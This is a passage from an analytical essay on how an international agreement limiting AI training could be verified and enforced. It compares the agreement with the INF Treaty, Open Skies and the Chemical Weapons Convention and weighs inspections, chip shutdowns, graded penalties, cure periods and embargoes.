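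This would have changed little in the INF dispute. The United States would have asked to inspect the 9M729, and Russia would have refused. Russia also used the consensus rule in the Open Skies commission to block a ruling against it over the Georgian border.

Still, a refusal would be useful evidence of cheating. The party that has set off one alarm has a two in three chance of being a cheater. Suppose that a cheater refuses an inspection 90% of the time and an honest party, worried about its secrets, refuses 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating to about 86%. A second alarm would be stronger evidence, raising it to 97%, and the inspected state can always cite its military secrets as the reason for refusing.

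The draft is stricter about chips that inspectors already monitor. If the technical body decided that it could not tell what certain chips were doing, their owner would have to turn them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the owner. Under a similar rule in the INF Treaty, Russia would have had to ground the 9M729 until it could prove the missile's range, and the United States would have had to take its launchers in Romania out of service until it could prove that they could not fire Tomahawks. Washington would have disliked that, but the rule would have treated both countries' complaints the same way.

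This is probably the most useful idea in the draft, because a party that withheld information from inspectors would lose the use of its chips. But hospitals, banks and armies may depend on those chips, and an accuser could shut down a rival's data centres by raising doubts that nobody could quickly answer. The draft also gives inspectors less access to facilities that affect national security. A party could exploit that exception, as Russia exploited air safety to refuse the flight near Orenburg.

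An AI agreement could also repeat the dispute over Abkhazia and South Ossetia. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. If Chinese inspectors entered a factory at the Taiwanese government's invitation, they would be treating Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan could hardly admit them on terms that made it a Chinese province. The parties could therefore fail to agree on who should give permission, even if they all wanted the factory inspected.

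Several parts of the draft deal with what a state could do after leaving. The Executive Council could cap the production of AI chips so that no party had a large stock it could use to race ahead after withdrawing. Before anyone sold chipmaking equipment to a party, the Council would have to consider the risk that the buyer would leave. Members normally could not sell AI chips to a state outside the agreement. They would also have promised to help stop such a state from building superintelligence, or at least not to hinder efforts to stop it.

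Leaving would therefore hurt a state far more than leaving the INF Treaty or Open Skies did. That should deter opportunists and would make an exit better evidence of a sincere complaint. But the rules on chip sales treat all non-members alike, whether they never joined or left because a partner was cheating. An honest state could discover a violation, watch the violator block an inspection, leave in protest and then face an embargo.

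The embargo would also affect some states more than others. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, so the United States would suffer only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers joined in. These suppliers could hurt a state that left, whereas the allies that objected to the Open Skies exit could do little more than publish their regret. But the suppliers might not dare to act against the United States, since several depend on American protection.

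### Ways to respond without leaving

One way to avoid the veto is to let inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, stopping a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of the Executive Council, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Neutral inspectors under such a rule could provide the second check that raises 67% to 97%, and give other governments better evidence than the accuser's word.

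There are good reasons to doubt this would be enough. No member of the convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, which suggests that governments find even this procedure awkward to use. An inspection may also come too late, because a cheater with a day's warning can erase records and move drives, though it can't easily hide a building full of chips. And the United States and China may refuse to sign anything that lets outsiders into their most secret data centres. They may join only if they can veto inspections, in which case the agreement should at least attach a consequence to blocking one, such as requiring the owner to turn the suspected chips off.

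Graded penalties would match the response to the strength of the evidence. An AI agreement might use steps like these:

| Evidence | Response | How the accused can end it |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | The suspected chips go off and inspectors visit within a day | The inspectors find no violation |
| A second, independent alarm | Deliveries of new chips stop | It accounts for the chips and their use |
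| A neutral finding of a violation | All members impose sanctions | It gives up the hidden chips and accepts closer monitoring |
| Continued violation or refusal | Members suspend the agreement with the violator | It complies for a fixed period |

In the example with 1,000 parties, 45 honest ones would have to accept a visit and a short shutdown, but only about two would lose chip deliveries by mistake. Under a rule that allowed exit after one alarm, all 45 could lose the agreement. Because the last step is suspension, the agreement would still exist and the violator could return to it.

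A patient cheater could exploit graduated penalties by stopping just short of what would trigger each step, or by accepting the early penalties. Russia put up with the American countermeasures under New START for three years. The repeated-game formula also implies that a hidden violation needs a larger penalty than a visible one, so the early steps would do little to deter secret training. They would mainly help members find out whether the violation was real. If the evidence already pointed to a large and dangerous training run, members would need to go straight to the later steps, and someone would have to be able to make that decision quickly.

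A cure period gives an accused state a reason to comply only if it comes before the accuser decides to leave. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days in December 2018, six weeks after Trump announced the INF exit. Under Open Skies, Ford would not tell Russia what it had to do. An AI agreement could avoid both mistakes by listing the acceptable cures in advance, such as declaring a hidden cluster or admitting inspectors to it, and by ruling out a withdrawal notice until the cure period ends.

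The accused party might use the time to finish the banned work. In 60 days, a hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s could complete four training runs at the banned level, one after another. The suspected chips would therefore have to stay off during that period, which is possible only if inspectors know where they are. Some violations also have no good cure. INF inspectors could watch workers crush a missile, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model or that its researchers have forgotten how they trained it. For such cases the agreement would need a substitute, perhaps a long reduction in the violator's permitted computing power to offset what it had gained.

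Penalties should also not reward the accuser. When the United States punished Russia by leaving the INF Treaty, it gained the right to build missiles that some of its officials already wanted for use against China. An AI agreement could require the accuser to keep observing the training limits while the members together withheld chips from the violator. The accuser then couldn't free itself from the limits by inventing or exaggerating a charge. It would also pass the test of whether an accuser accepts a burden itself, since it would stay bound by the limits while asking others to act.

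Even an embargo can benefit an accuser that is the violator's main rival. The United States already restricts the chips China can buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers under licence, and Washington tightened its rules again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, as AsiaOne reported. If an American accusation led to an embargo, China would probably see it as a continuation of that policy, and China would have little left to lose. MIRI's draft would change this, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors monitored the chips. China would gain access to chips by joining and lose it by cheating, much as the Soviet Union stood to lose a new treaty by keeping its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

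The more serious objection is that nobody may bother to impose a penalty that brings them no benefit. Iklé thought that governments already had too many reasons to overlook violations. Alexander Lanoszka's defence of the INF exit also applies here, because an accuser that keeps to the limits while a cheater ignores them restrains only itself. A compromise would let the accuser match whatever a neutral body found the violator had done, and no more. If the violator had trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the accuser could do so too, under inspection. This would keep the accuser from falling far behind, but each violation would then lead to a second powerful model.

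### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In some ways an AI agreement would be easier to enforce than the INF Treaty. Inspectors could monitor declared data centres all day, whereas nobody could watch every 9M729 battalion. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and neutral experts can repeat a disputed computation more easily than a missile flight. Harack and colleagues found good prospects for verifying data centres even when they assumed, pessimistically, that developers would learn to train large models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve rapidly.

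Fragments of the 9M729 missile in Ukraine gave outsiders strong evidence of its range six years after the INF Treaty had ended. A secret training run might leave no comparable physical evidence. If a state accused its partner of one and left the agreement, the world might never find out whether the accusation was true, and the accuser's reputation would depend on what people had believed at the time.

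It would also be harder to tell who had broken the agreement. Only a government could have built and deployed the 9M729, but private companies train most AI models. A company might break the limits without its government's knowledge, or a government might falsely claim that one had. The managerial school's remedies, such as technical help and better procedures, make more sense for a government that can't control its companies than for one that is deliberately hiding a violation. Outsiders would often struggle to tell which was the case, so the agreement should make each state responsible for stopping any violation it learns of on its territory.

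An AI limit can also become outdated even if everyone obeys it. The INF Treaty's 500 km range threshold meant the same thing in 2019 as in 1987. But if algorithms keep improving, models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations will become more capable each year, and the parties will have to lower the limit or accept more risk. A government that wanted to leave could then cite changed circumstances, as George W. Bush did when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without accusing anyone of a violation.

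Countries outside an AI agreement could also put pressure on its members to leave. Moscow and Washington lost interest in the INF Treaty partly because China and others were building the missiles it banned, but that took about two decades. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, a developer in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have a reason to leave a two-sided AI agreement almost from the start, unless they brought other countries in or kept chips away from them.

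The comparison between these treaties and AI agreements is weakest on the penalty for violations. An American missile in Europe could offset a Russian one, so leaving the INF Treaty and arming made some sense as a punishment. But a government that believes superintelligence would endanger everyone can't sensibly punish a rival for trying to build it by trying to build it too. Its threat to leave would be hard to believe, and carrying out the threat would add to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that did not share this fear could make the threat convincingly, but its partners would have reason to doubt that it had ever wanted the limits.
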